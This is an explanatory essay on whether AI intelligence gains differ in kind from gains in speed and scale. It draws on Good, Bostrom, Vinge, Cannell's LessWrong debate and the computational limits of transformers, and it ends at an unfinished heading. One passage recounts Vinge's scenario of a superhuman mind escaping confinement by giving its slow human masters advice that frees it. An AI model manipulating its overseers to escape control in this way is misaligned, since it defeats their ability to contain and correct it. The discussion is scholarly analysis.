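# Qualitative and quantitative gains in intelligence

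## The question and the ideas behind it

Intelligence can improve in quantity or in quality, and chess illustrates the difference. Suppose a club player gets ten times as long to think about every move. The player looks at more lines of play, follows each one further and catches blunders they would otherwise have missed. Now suppose the same player has only the original time but learns a new principle, for instance that a rook is usually best placed behind a passed pawn. Moves the player never used to consider now come to mind at once. Both changes help the player win games, but it is less obvious whether they are the same sort of change.

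A quantitative gain in intelligence is more of the same thinking, whether through more speed, more copies of the thinker, more memory or more computing power. A qualitative gain is an improvement in how well a mind or machine thinks that doesn't reduce to any of those. This second definition depends mostly on what "how well" means, and people who argue about AI have given the phrase quite different meanings.

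Chess programs let us separate the two more cleanly than a human player does. A program such as Leela Chess Zero has a neural network, which has learned from a very large number of games to judge a position immediately, and a search routine, which plays out possible continuations. A user can switch off the search and make the program rely on the network's judgement alone. A commenter on Jacob Cannell's *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* (2023), a forum post about AI, did this and set the network against a fairly weak computer opponent. The network outplayed its opponent positionally and reached a won game, then threw the win away with a move that looked strong but had a simple refutation. One game is weak evidence, but this failure is consistent with good judgement and no means of checking it. Extra time would not have helped, because a network without search gives the same answer however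 long it runs. The commenter, who could calculate, expected to do much better against such a program in a slower game.

So thinking time and learned judgement are separate ingredients, at least in this machine, but they may not differ in kind. With enough time, a player could work out by brute calculation what another player knows from the principle about rooks, and the network got its judgement from a vast amount of computing. Perhaps a principle is stored calculation. *Knowledge Reasoning and Superintelligence*, an essay on how very capable AI systems might work, separates crystallized intelligence, the knowledge a system already holds, from fluid intelligence, the ability to reason on the spot. By that division, the player with the new principle knows more and the player with the slow clock reasons for longer, but it isn't clear that either has become a better reasoner.

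### Good's argument, self-improvement and takeoff

The distinction matters well beyond chess, largely because of an argument the British statistician I. J. Good made in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design better machines than people can, those machines could design better ones again, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make". He also wanted it built, and his paper opens by claiming that human survival depends on building it early.

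The argument is short, and it leaves open how the machine surpasses people. A machine that only thought faster would presumably reach the same designs as human engineers, but sooner, while one that thought better might reach designs they would never have found. Good seems to have had more than speed in mind. In a line from organism.earth's collection of his quotations, he said that machines had the advantage in speed and accuracy at routine calculation and people had the advantage in imagination, so a machine that beat people at everything would have to be more imaginative too. Later statements of the argument are also ambiguous. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers describes each generation of machines creating more intelligent ones, which fits either reading.

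People now use the term recursive self-improvement for the loop in this argument, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then do the same. Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses the term very broadly. It covers an AI that improves its own files and an AI that builds an entirely new system, as well as cases where people still do almost all of the work or the gains quickly fizzle out. In that broad sense the process has already begun. Ord's examples include a 2016 project that used AI to find better ways of training neural networks, a more efficient method of multiplying matrices that an AI system designed in 2022, and the use of AI by 2026 to help write the code for new AI systems. Such a loop can run for years and deliver steady, unspectacular progress without leading to an explosion.

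Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* supplied much of the vocabulary, called a takeoff fast if it lasts minutes, hours or days, moderate if it lasts months or years, and slow if it lasts decades or centuries. He also named a point along the way the "crossover". *Superintelligence 6*, a post from an online reading group on the book, describes it as the point where most of the inputs to further improvement start to come from the AI itself.

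### Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence

Bostrom's book also divided superintelligence into three forms, which correspond roughly to thinking faster, having more thinkers and thinking better.

A speed superintelligence can do what a human mind can do, but much faster. The blog post *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024) reproduces Bostrom's illustrations. A mind running a million times faster than a person would do a millennium of intellectual work in one working day (eight hours times a million is a little over 900 years). At ten thousand times human speed, it could watch a dropped teacup fall for hours, and could order a replacement and read a couple of scientific papers before the cup hit the carpet. But the definition doesn't require such a mind to have any thought that an ordinary person couldn't have had, given centuries.

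A collective superintelligence is made up of many lesser minds that together do far better than any thinking system that exists today, and do so in a wide range of broad fields. *Collective superintelligence*, an entry on the effective altruism movement's EA Forum, gives Bostrom's definition. A collective does best at work that splits into parts, and it improves when it adds members or organises them better. Gains from better organisation are hard to classify as purely quantitative, because a laboratory that reorganises itself well can do more with the same people thinking at the same speed.

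Bostrom defines a quality superintelligence as a system that is at least as fast as a human mind and qualitatively much more intelligent. The definition doesn't explain "qualitatively", which he illustrates by comparing humans with other animals, and people who have a certain cognitive capability with people who lack it. *Superintelligence 5*, the reading group's 2014 post on this chapter, more usefully describes a quality superintelligence as one that can carry out intellectual tasks that humans can't manage in practice, but needn't be faster or better at the tasks they can.

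The post compares this to baking. A baker can improve by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes or baking better ones. Improvements in quality are the hardest to quantify, for both cakes and thinking. A person running at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet ten times faster. Ten people searching in parallel would find it only a bit sooner than one, unless they worked out a clever way to complement each other. According to the post, there is no obvious way to multiply the quality of someone's thinking by a factor such as ten, let alone predict how that would affect the search.

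Bostrom thought that each form suits different tasks, which he called its "direct reach", but that each could eventually lead to the others, so their "indirect reach" is the same. A fast enough mind, for example, has time to invent a better one. If he was right, the difference between speed and quality affects what machines can do first and how long the rest takes, but not what they could ultimately do. According to Bostrom's chapter, the quantitative advantages of digital hardware include components that are ten million times faster than neurons, communicate about two million times faster, and aren't limited in number by the size of a skull.

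### The exchange of April 2023

On 27 April 2023, Cannell published his post on LessWrong, an online forum that has long discussed AI risk. The question took its precise form in the comments. Cannell was arguing against Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk associated with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and against the scenario known as "foom". He described foom as an AI becoming orders of magnitude more intelligent within days or hours, going from the capability of one person to that of a whole civilisation. He considered this possible but unlikely.

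His reasons were mostly an engineer's. To shape the world, an agent has to predict the consequences of its actions, and good prediction takes a great deal of computation. Cannell therefore bounded a system's total intelligence with a simple product:

intelligence = (intelligence per operation) × (operations per joule) × (joules available)

A matching product uses dollars instead of joules, and the lower total sets the limit. For a foom, something on the right-hand side has to increase quickly by several orders of magnitude. Cannell argued that hardware can't, since new chips take months or years to arrive, though a commenter on his earlier post, *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, had stressed that people can keep expanding an AI's hardware in a way they can't expand a brain. Cannell thought that most of the uncertainty lay in the first factor, intelligence per operation. A qualitative gain would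 show up there, because it would get more out of the same computing.

Humans seem to be a problem for this view. Cannell himself said that our brains are ordinary primate brains, scaled up a bit and trained for longer, yet people can do far more than chimpanzees. He answered that humans were, in some sense, a foom that had already happened, because language let people pass on knowledge so that each generation could build on the last. He argued that such a transition happens only once.

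A commenter questioned this, writing that the methods of science and the insights of mathematics also seem to enhance intelligence qualitatively. Another participant suggested that the disagreement was partly one of "ontological taste". This participant thought it reasonable to treat the move to cumulative culture as special if it made every later innovation possible, but said the commenter was free to call the later ones qualitative too. The commenter cared less about the label than about the practical question of how much more intelligence one can get from a given amount of computing, and how quickly. A mathematical idea that makes a program shorter and faster, with less memory use and better output, provides most of the answer, and there have been many such ideas in history.

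The two sides were closer on the facts than their tone suggests. Both accepted that ideas since the dawn of culture have made humanity far more capable. They never agreed on whether the original transition differs in kind from everything after it, or whether more transitions of that size remain.

### Three definitions, and why the choice matters

A qualitative gain can be defined in three ways. On the residual definition, it is any gain that speed and numbers don't explain. On the threshold definition, it is a change from lacking some general capacity to having it, as when a species begins to accumulate culture. On the unlocking definition, it is a gain that makes a wide range of further problems or abilities reachable. The chess player's new principle probably meets the residual definition and surely fails the threshold one. Whether it meets the unlocking definition depends on how much else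 it makes reachable.

The choice bears on whether AI could surpass people by more than its computing power suggests. Cannell estimated that a human lifetime of learning takes the equivalent of 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and thought that training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, might have used about 10²⁵. He held that the abilities of such a system can be roughly predicted from the amount of computing used to train it. If so, knowing the size of the computer gives a fair idea of how far the machine can surpass people.

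Another commenter under the same post raised an apparent counterexample. Einstein's scientific output was far greater than an average person's, with no increase in computing, so why couldn't software go further in the same direction? The reply was that fame exaggerates the gap between Einstein and contemporaries such as Lorentz and Minkowski, and that human ability levels off near the top. Some 100 billion people have lived, and nobody in the discussion pointed to one with ten times the ability of the mathematician John von Neumann. This is a fair point about people but weaker evidence about machines, which needn't share whatever limits human brains.

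Raising the ceiling on intelligence would have large consequences. In *Superintelligence*, a short essay that shares its title with his later book, Bostrom (2009) called human brain power arguably the chief rate-limiting factor in the development of civilisation. Yet formal work on intelligence explosions has mostly studied quantitative gains. Ord points out that recent models often measure an AI's computational efficiency, so they describe an explosion in the supply of labour, with each labourer no cleverer than before. Ord regards such models as something of a lower bound, because at every step an AI could also research how to make itself more intelligent, and considers the lack of modelling of that possibility an important gap.

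## Better thinking as distinct from faster thinking or more thinkers

The residual definition counts as a gain in quality whatever one mind can do that another can't, excluding anything that extra speed or extra thinkers would account for. This definition only works if something remains after those exclusions, and a well-known argument that something does uses the example of a dog.

In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge distinguished "weak superhumanity", a human-level mind running faster, from "strong superhumanity", which would be something more, though he found it hard to say precisely what. He described the weak kind while arguing that people couldn't keep a superhuman machine locked up. He asked readers to imagine being prisoners in their own homes, with masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. Over several years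 of their own time, the prisoners would come up with advice for the masters that happened to set them free. To illustrate how the strong kind differs, he asked whether a dog's mind, running at very high speed through a thousand years of a dog's life, would ever arrive at a human insight.

Most people answer no. This is an intuition, since nobody has run a dog's mind at high speed, but it separates better thinking from faster thinking. Vinge added in brackets that a cleverly rewired dog mind, run at the same speed, might turn out differently. His revised text, *Technological Singularity* (1993), unfortunately omits this aside, which identifies the mind's design as what is missing.

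Speed also has limits. Vinge expected a weakly superhuman mind to burn out within a few weeks of outside time. At a million times human speed, one week of outside time is about 19,000 years for the mind, and he thought that after a few thousand years a mind of fixed capacity would resemble a repeating tape loop. More memory would help, but that is also a quantitative gain.

### Animals and missing abilities

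Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) makes a similar case with real animals. Other species have no complex language, make rudimentary tools at best, and have very limited powers of planning and abstract reasoning. Bostrom argued that differences in raw computing power don't fully explain this. Elephant and whale brains probably have more computing power than ours, and a sperm whale's brain is about five times the size of a person's. Group size doesn't seem to explain it either, since small, isolated bands of hunter-gatherers have many of the distinctively human abilities and ants in large, orderly colonies don't. Bostrom attributed a significant part of the human advantage to the architecture of our brains.

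The point about hunter-gatherers is weaker than it looks, for a reason Bostrom gives in an endnote. An isolated band may speak a language that a much larger community developed, and use tools that a larger population invented. Even a band that has always lived alone learns from its ancestors, so it is part of a collective that includes past generations. Some of what looks like individual human quality is therefore the stored work of other people, and the two are hard to separate. His example of chimpanzees and dolphins under intensive human training avoids part of this problem. These animals have human teachers and still don't develop these abilities to anything like the human level, which suggests that their brains lack something, even if it is only the capacity to use what others know.

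Bostrom's other evidence comes from people who lack one particular ability. People with congenital amusia can't hum or recognise simple tunes but are normal in most other respects. Some autistic people have striking difficulties with social cognition but function well in other areas. He concluded that these talents need specialised circuitry as well as general processing power. If so, there may be talents that no human has, and a system with no more computing power than a brain could have them and gain enormously. He thought a new set of mental modules as useful as the ones behind language would make us superintelligent.

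That last step goes well beyond the evidence. Amusia shows that a brain can lose an ability while keeping its general power, but not that a further ability exists that would be as valuable as language. Amusia also has little effect on a person's life outside music. The cases also suggest that minds have many separate qualities, and it is unclear why these should form a single thing called quality.

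### Is the definition empty?

A member of the 2014 reading group objected that Bostrom's definition of quality superintelligence is circular because it uses the phrase "vastly qualitatively smarter" to explain quality. The member would have preferred to define it as the ability to solve vastly more complex problems.

The complaint is correct about the wording. Bostrom himself called the concept "somewhat murky" and explained it by comparison, requiring the system to surpass us in quality at least as far as we surpass elephants, dolphins or chimpanzees. That comparison shows roughly how big the gap should be, but not what "quality" means. The proposed replacement is more informative, but it needs a measure of complexity that doesn't depend on who is solving the problem, since a task like multiplying two 1,000-digit numbers is laborious for a person but trivial for a laptop.

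Another member thought the label didn't describe a real category. We routinely give numbers for computers' speed, computing power and quantity, but in 2014 we didn't routinely do so for their ability to process language, so that ability counted as "qualitative", "at least for the moment". On this view, the label lumps together every improvement that lacks a simple measure, and generality would be a more natural category.

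This objection is more serious because it makes the classification depend on what we can currently measure. Researchers now score language ability on many tests, but writing those tests didn't turn the abilities from qualities into quantities. Some qualitative differences will probably never be quantified anyway. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, argue that nobody can reduce general intelligence to a single linear quantity without making arbitrary choices.

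Defining a qualitative gain in intelligence as whatever faster thinking and more thinkers don't explain can still be useful. Economists have long estimated technical progress in much the same way, as the part of economic growth that extra labour and capital don't explain. They learn something from its size even though it combines better machines, better management and measurement errors. The residual definition of a qualitative gain can likewise show that something besides speed and numbers contributed, but identifying it takes further investigation.

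### The argument that quality is only speed

A more radical objection is that nothing is left over at all. It starts from a result at the foundations of computer science and goes roughly as follows:

1. A Turing machine can compute anything that is computable. (A Turing machine is an imaginary device that reads and writes symbols on a tape, one at a time, according to a fixed table of rules. This premise is known as the Church–Turing thesis.)
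2. A person with enough paper and enough time can follow any such table of rules by hand.
3. A better mind, whatever its design, works by computing.
4. So a better mind computes nothing that a person couldn't.
5. So it only gets there sooner, and quality is just a kind of speed.

Few people in this debate reject the first premise. Some philosophers reject the third, but most of those who expect very capable AI accept it. The reading group had more trouble with the second. One member, drawing on the experience of emulating a Turing machine for a class, thought that even a massive team of people would struggle, because people are slow and error-prone at something as simple as double-entry bookkeeping. Another replied that people can work around errors. If a clerk gets 5% of steps wrong at random, doing each step three times and taking the majority answer cuts the error rate to about 0.7%, and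 more repetition lowers it further. Repetition only takes more time, so the premise survives this objection.

Memory is a bigger problem for this argument. A Turing machine has an unlimited tape, whereas a person has a finite brain and a finite life. Paper extends the person's memory, but then the person and the paper are doing the computing together. The philosopher John Searle imagined someone who answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book, without knowing a word of the language. Even if the whole arrangement understands Chinese, the person in it doesn't. Likewise, someone who worked through a better mind's thoughts on paper, step by step, might not understand any of them.

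The physicist David Deutsch defends a related idea, that people are "universal explainers". On the Dwarkesh Podcast, the host asked him whether every human can explain whatever the smartest humans can. The host noted that about 21–24% of Americans fall into the lowest level of a national literacy survey, meaning they can't reliably total a bank deposit slip, and asked whether they could have come up with the theory of quantum computing. The host also doubted that anyone can easily expand a brain's speed and memory. A defender of universality could reply that such people would manage with enough time and help, but their helpers might do most of the thinking.

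The same problem affects the move from the second premise to the fourth. A person can only follow a procedure they already have, and finding the right one is usually the hard part. A member of the reading group imagined giving a monkey an absurdly fast universal computer. The monkey might know what it wanted, such as unlimited bananas, but have no idea how to use the computer to get it. Bostrom made much the same point in an endnote. He wrote that someone with an IQ of 85, and perhaps even a gifted and docile chimpanzee, could learn to carry out the steps of a Turing machine, but that the person still wouldn't, for practical purposes, develop general relativity independently.

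### What a faster machine can buy

A defender of the argument can reply that the person could also find the procedure by trying every possible one in turn. This is true in principle, but the search would take too long.

A lock with 40 on/off switches has about a trillion possible settings, and each extra switch doubles that number. If one machine can try all the settings of the 40-switch lock in a day, a machine 1,000 times faster can open a lock with only about 10 more switches in the same time, because ten doublings multiply the work by 1,024. A machine a million times faster can handle about 20 more. For any problem where the work doubles with each added unit of size, even an enormous increase in speed lets a machine solve problems only a few units larger.

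Speed helps more with other problems. If the number of steps grows in proportion to the size of the problem, a machine that is 1,000 times faster can solve problems 1,000 times larger in the same time. If the number of steps grows with the square of the size, it can solve problems about 32 times larger.

If the original machine instead uses a better method, so that each added unit of problem size raises the work by a tenth rather than doubling it, the same day's work covers a problem of about 290 units, up from 40. With the old method, the machine would have to be about 10⁷⁵ times faster to solve a problem that large. The claim that quality is only speed holds here only if speed includes speeds that no physical machine will ever have.

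The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, argues that some quantitative gaps are so vast that we have to consider them qualitative as well. He compares them to the difference between reading a 400-page book and reading every possible 400-page book. His main example comes from a letter that the logician Kurt Gödel wrote in 1956. A computer can in principle find out whether a mathematical statement has a proof of at most 1,000 symbols by checking every candidate. But there are about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ candidates, and the universe will have decayed into black holes and radiation long before the search ends. Mathematicians do find long proofs, so they can't be relying on exhaustive search.

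AI may already have found a better method of this sort. In 2026 a model produced one for 3-SAT, a family of hard logic puzzles, and the proof-checking program Lean checked the result step by step. According to an explanation relayed in Twyman's *Another AI Breakthrough*, the work still grows enormously with the size of the puzzle, but much more slowly than doubling, because the method skips most of the combinations. Many researchers had assumed that no such shortcut existed. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who proposed that assumption in 1999, are leading a review of the result.

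Better thinking also has limits. In November 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic independently proved the 1979 conjecture VP ≠ VNP, as the Czech technology site Root.cz reported in *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026). It implies that some easily defined quantities can't be calculated efficiently by arithmetic. One is the permanent of a matrix. Its formula looks almost identical to that of the determinant, which computers calculate easily, but no mind will find an efficient arithmetic method for the permanent in general, however well it thinks. The best-known question of this type, whether every puzzle with an easily checked solution is also easy to solve, remains open.

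These cases suggest a more precise way to tell quality from speed. A faster clock shortens every task by the same factor, whereas a better method might shorten one task by a factor of three, another by 10⁷⁵, and the rest not at all. A commenter in the reading group similarly observed that steady gains in speed reduce the time for each task steadily, while steady gains in quality can make the time for certain tasks fall suddenly and sharply. In the commenter's example, a new version of a program that finds approximate solutions guarantees results within 15% of the best possible, and any task that needed that accuracy suddenly becomes quick.

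Replies in the thread showed how easily better thinking and faster or more thinking can substitute for each other on ordinary tasks. A researcher who works faster can run an experiment more times and so lower its error rate. A statistician can redesign a clinical trial to get more information from each patient, but the old design can yield as much if the trial enrols more patients. So the distinction is sharp only where extra effort barely improves the result.

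### Direct and indirect reach

Bostrom accepts most of the universality argument. He grants in an endnote that all three forms of superintelligence, and an average person with unlimited scrap paper, can compute the same things. But he is concerned with what each can achieve in practice, with finite memory and in reasonable time.

His two kinds of reach separate these questions. Indirect reach, which is the same for all three forms, includes whatever a system could do by first building something more capable. Present-day humanity belongs in the same class if it can eventually build any of them. (A dog presumably doesn't, which is one reason why some people think of universality as a line that a species crosses once.)

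The three forms differ in their direct reach, which is what a system can do as it stands. Bostrom thought that speed suits long chains of sequential steps, and that a collective has an advantage where work needs many perspectives and skills. He thought quality would be the most capable "in some vague sense", because it could solve problems that are practically out of reach for the other two. He expected these problems to have many interdependent parts, with no way to check one step on its own, and to need concepts too deep or complicated for people to discover or use effectively. He suggested some kinds of art, strategy and scientific breakthrough as examples, and speculated that philosophy has progressed so slowly because the human cortex is badly suited to it.

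This is a good reply, but it concedes a lot. If no computable problem is closed to people in principle, then a quality superintelligence isn't a different kind of mind in the strictest sense. It can solve certain problems with the time and resources available, and which problems those are depends on how much of each there is. A task that is beyond a person's direct reach this year may be within it over a century. Bostrom also wrote, in a note to his next chapter, that the distinction between speed and quality is "anyhow blurred" for AI systems that don't imitate the brain, which are the kind that companies have built.

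### Can a crowd replace a better thinker?

The residual definition also subtracts extra thinkers. Katja Grace, who ran the reading group, compared them with extra speed in *Superintelligence 5* and found three disadvantages. A group helps only if the task splits into parts that people can do at the same time. Its members have to put effort into communicating. And it can't produce any single piece of work as fast as a comparable fast thinker could. So it seems that a fast mind can do anything a comparable group can, at least as well.

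Grace saw a possible exception in the different knowledge and approaches that a group's members bring. But she didn't count this as an advantage of groups in general, since a single fast mind could also take different approaches at different times. That may be hard to do, because people who have worked on a problem for years often can't approach it afresh. Still, if Grace is right, a crowd of similar minds usually won't solve a problem that a very fast mind can't.

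Bostrom doubted that an office building full of hacks could produce the equal of *In Search of Lost Time*, the work of one genius. Yet he also thought that large numbers of people could achieve a great deal. He imagined "MegaEarth", a planet with our technology and a million times our population. If a scientist of Newton's or Einstein's calibre appears once in every 10 billion people, MegaEarth has 700,000 of them alive at once, and its science advances very quickly. Because its population includes these better thinkers, the example is little evidence of what a million mediocre scientists could do.

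A member of the reading group disputed even that. Europe had fewer than 200 million people in 1700 and still produced Newton, and the world now has perhaps a thousand times as many trained composers as it once did, but not a thousand Mozarts. The member had used four lists of significant advances to calculate that advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000. The number of scientists probably rose by about as much, so the total number of advances barely changed. The member blamed organisation, arguing that a scientific community can notice, recognise and spread only so many discoveries, however many people are making them.

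Others thought that earlier scientists had taken the easy discoveries. One had worked on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick. The first experiments were simple enough for many people to do and led to a Nobel prize. A few years later, a publishable result required stacking two pristine sheets with an insulator between them, attaching wires at exact positions and then destroying the base underneath, without damaging any surface. This member also asked whether anyone believed that science would keep its present pace if it shrank to its size in 1700.

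As another participant admitted, the historical record is consistent with all of these explanations, but they imply different things about quality. If organisation is the bottleneck, a better-run crowd could do far more with the minds it has. If the easy discoveries are gone, each added person contributes less, and better thinkers would face the same harder problems, though they might handle them better. Bostrom thought that a collective could become so tightly integrated that it turned into a single mind, and even a quality superintelligence. The crowd would then be a better thinker itself, so the question of whether a crowd can replace one would no longer have a clear answer.

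### Ordinary intelligence with better equipment

One critic of the word "superintelligence" would drop the idea of quality altogether. This critic argued that when prominent researchers explain the word, they list faster processing, larger memory, instant sharing of knowledge between copies and the ability to self-improve, all of which are better equipment for the same kind of thinking. A dragster is much faster than a bicycle, but both are wheeled vehicles and obey the same physics. The critic considered "super-equipped intelligence" a better name.

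The first of the critic's two main arguments depends entirely on a theory that intelligence consists of exactly eight ways of dealing with constraints such as missing information and limited resources. On this theory, a machine might use all eight supremely well, but it couldn't discover a ninth. The critic conceded that the theory could be wrong. The argument also doesn't address the kind of gain in the lock example, where the better method needn't involve any new basic operation but still did what no realistic amount of extra speed could.

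The critic's second argument was that an expert can explain anything to a motivated learner who has enough time, so an answer that nobody could explain to humans even in principle wouldn't be superior and might be noise. Mathematics has since provided a partial test. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), mathematicians believed that the 166-page proof was correct but had found it very hard to learn anything from. Javier Gómez-Serrano, a mathematician at Brown University, thought it could help advance the field after "some serious re-writing".

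That shows an answer can be right, and better than anything humans had, before anyone has gained much understanding from it. It doesn't refute the critic, since a rewritten proof may turn out to be teachable. The phrase "enough time" also brings back the universality argument. A person who needs ten thousand years to follow an explanation will never follow it in practice, even if they could in principle.

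*Is "intelligence" a simple scalar quantity?*, a page in the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), responds to the objection that talk of superintelligence treats intelligence as a fluid that researchers can just keep pumping out of the ground. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that intelligence isn't one simple quantity, that more hardware won't always produce more of it, and that more intelligence won't always bring more power. But they note that animal intelligence isn't one simple quantity either, and humans still far outclass chimpanzees. They call that gap clear and qualitative, and argue that a similar one could open between AI and humans.

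The chimpanzee comparison works well against the claim that superintelligence needs a single scale, because one mind can outclass another at nearly everything that matters without either having an exact score. It works less well against the critic, who could accept that humans outclass chimpanzees and still deny that a similar gap is possible above humans. Whether it is possible depends on what the gap between chimpanzees and humans consists of, which the comparison doesn't settle.

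## Changes that can happen only once

One account of the gap between chimpanzees and people implies that nothing like it can happen again. The account relies on the threshold definition, by which a gain is qualitative if it takes a mind from lacking some general capacity to having it. Unlike the residual definition, this one requires people to name what changed. It also has the odd consequence that, if the capacity is all or nothing, a mind can acquire it only once, and every later gain improves something the mind already has.

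Few capacities are obviously all or nothing. People learn to swim or speak French gradually, and it would be hard to name the day they became able to do it. The best candidates for all-or-nothing capacities come from the theory of computation.

### Universality and metasystem transitions

Alan Turing described the clearest case in 1936. Most machines do one job, but he showed that a single "universal" machine could do the job of any other if given a description of it. A phone can imitate a 1980s games console, and the console's processor could imitate the phone if it had enough extra memory and time. A pocket calculator that only does arithmetic can't imitate either of them, however fast it runs. Universal machines differ in speed and memory but not in what they can compute in principle, so some people conclude that qualitative differences in intelligence are only differences in speed.

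Deutsch generalised the idea in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He noticed that people often improve a system gradually, for some limited purpose, until a small change suddenly makes it universal in its domain. He called this the "jump to universality". Numerals are one of his examples. Roman numerals get longer as numbers grow, and eventually someone has to invent a new symbol. When a digit's value depends on its position, ten symbols are enough to write every whole number.

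In *The Phenomenon of Science* (1977), the cyberneticist Valentin Turchin described a different sort of threshold, the metasystem transition, at which a new mechanism begins to control a set of systems that already existed. An animal whose reflexes are all fixed salivates only at food. If it develops a way of controlling its reflexes, so that experience can attach them to new triggers, it can learn to salivate at a bell. Turchin regarded human thinking as the control of such associations, and culture as the control of thinking.

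Universality has a ceiling, because nothing computes more than a universal machine does. Turchin's transitions, by contrast, build on each other, and he expected more of them. He even speculated that people might one day join their nervous systems.

### What a transformer can do with and without notes

Transformers, the neural networks behind current language models, pass their input through a fixed stack of layers, perhaps a hundred of them. Each layer does a great many calculations at once, but the number of layers is the same whether the input is ten words long or ten thousand. This limits how many steps in a single pass can each depend on the one before.

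In *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023), William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal worked out how the limit restricts what the network can compute. They proved that if the network stores its numbers with fairly realistic precision, everything it can compute in a single pass belongs to a class of problems called TC⁰. Circuits of a fixed depth can solve these problems using components that do basic logic and take majority votes. The number of components grows no faster than some power of the input's length.

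Suppose someone puts five different cups in a row, reads out a list of swaps and asks for the final order. A child can find it by moving the cups. But most complexity theorists believe that no TC⁰ circuits can do this for lists of every length, and if they are right, no transformer can do it in one pass. A deeper network may handle longer lists, but some lists will be too long for any given network.

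The result changes if the transformer can write down intermediate steps and read them back. It can note the order of the cups after each swap, and each note takes very little work. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2024), Merrill and Sabharwal showed that the gain depends on how many steps it writes:

- If the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, the transformer gains little.
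- If it grows in proportion to the length, the transformer can solve the cup problem, along with every other task that only requires keeping track of a fixed set of possible situations.
- If it can grow as any power of the length, the transformer can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps limited in the same way.

The last two results assume a slightly modified transformer. Zhiyuan Li and colleagues saw a similar pattern in practice in 2024, when they trained transformers to combine rearrangements of objects. Writing out the steps greatly improved accuracy, especially for networks with few layers. Merrill and Sabharwal's *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) shows that a transformer can also solve the cup problem by repeating some of its layers, adding only a fixed number of layers each time the input doubles in length. The theorems concern what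 a transformer could compute with ideal settings, but training may not find those settings.

There does seem to be a threshold here, but it isn't much like a one-time event. A transformer crosses it by taking more steps, which the residual definition would count as more of the same. There are also several levels of computational power between a single pass and a general-purpose computer, and each one makes new problems solvable. Similarly, some people can't multiply two six-digit numbers mentally but can do it on paper.

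### Cannell's argument

In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, Cannell draws on both universality and metasystem transitions to argue that humanity has already crossed the last threshold of this type. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Human brains are scaled-up primate brains.
2. Language let knowledge accumulate across lives.
3. This changed how ability grows. What a new mind could learn came to depend on how many people had lived and shared their knowledge.
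4. No further step of that kind exists, because a system is either universal or not, and it either shares its knowledge or loses it.
5. So AI won't repeat the leap that separated people from other apes.

The argument answers a commenter who told Cannell that good reasons for doubting a sudden leap in AI should also have ruled out the leap from chimpanzees to people, which happened. Cannell's limits on hardware and software efficiency don't obviously distinguish one leap from the other. The claim about culture does, because apes had not yet begun to accumulate knowledge, whereas AI systems start from a civilisation that has been doing so for a very long time.

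### Is the human brain a scaled-up primate brain?

The main evidence comes from counting cells. In a chapter of *In the Light of Evolution* (2013), Suzana Herculano-Houzel describes a method in which researchers turn each part of a brain into a liquid of free-floating cell nuclei and count the nuclei in a sample. By this method, the human brain has about 86 billion neurons and about 85 billion other cells. These numbers are roughly what one would expect for a generic primate brain of its size, as is the split between the cerebral cortex and the cerebellum.

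Brain size alone is a poor guide to the number of neurons, because brains scale differently in different groups of mammals. A tenfold increase in neurons makes a rodent brain about 35 times larger but a primate brain only about 10 or 11 times larger. A rodent brain as heavy as ours would have about 12 billion neurons. Herculano-Houzel predicted 28 billion for a chimpanzee and 33 billion for a gorilla. She considers whales more likely to follow the rodent scaling rule than the primate one, in which case a 3.65 kg whale brain might have only about 21 billion.

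This weakens Bostrom's argument from the size of whale and elephant brains. The elephant does have about 257 billion neurons, three times the human figure, but nearly all of them are in the cerebellum. According to *The elephant brain in numbers*, the elephant's cerebral cortex has only 5.6 billion, compared with about 8 billion for a chimpanzee and 9 billion for a gorilla or an orangutan. The review *The uniqueness of the human brain* gives 16 billion for humans.

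The widely cited figure of 86 billion neurons is uncertain. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, points out that it comes from the brains of four men, so the true average for the population could be anywhere from about 73 to 99 billion. Another group used the same method on the brains of five elderly women and found an average of 67 billion, with a range for the true average of about 61 to 73 billion. Roberto Lent, whose group produced the lower figure, still defended the standard one in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons* (2025). The dispute hardly matters for Cannell's purposes, because even 67 billion is more than twice the chimpanzee estimate, and neither figure is evidence of a new type of brain.

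Other evidence supports scaling. *Unraveling mechanisms of human brain evolution* reports that people have roughly twice as many cortical neurons as other great apes, but the same layers and the same proportions of cell types. The extra neurons seem to have gone into more modules of the existing design. However, this growth also brought more cortical areas, and more varied ones, so the layout of the cortex changed somewhat.

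It is less clear that neuron numbers explain what people can do. Three studies in the review of human uniqueness put the average number of cortical neurons at 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion, and in each study some individuals had about twice as many as others. The lowest individual figure was 7.2 billion, below the estimate for a chimpanzee. Differences in method may account for some of this variation. But if healthy people really vary that much, a doubling of cortical neurons can't by itself explain the ability to talk.

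### Degree or kind

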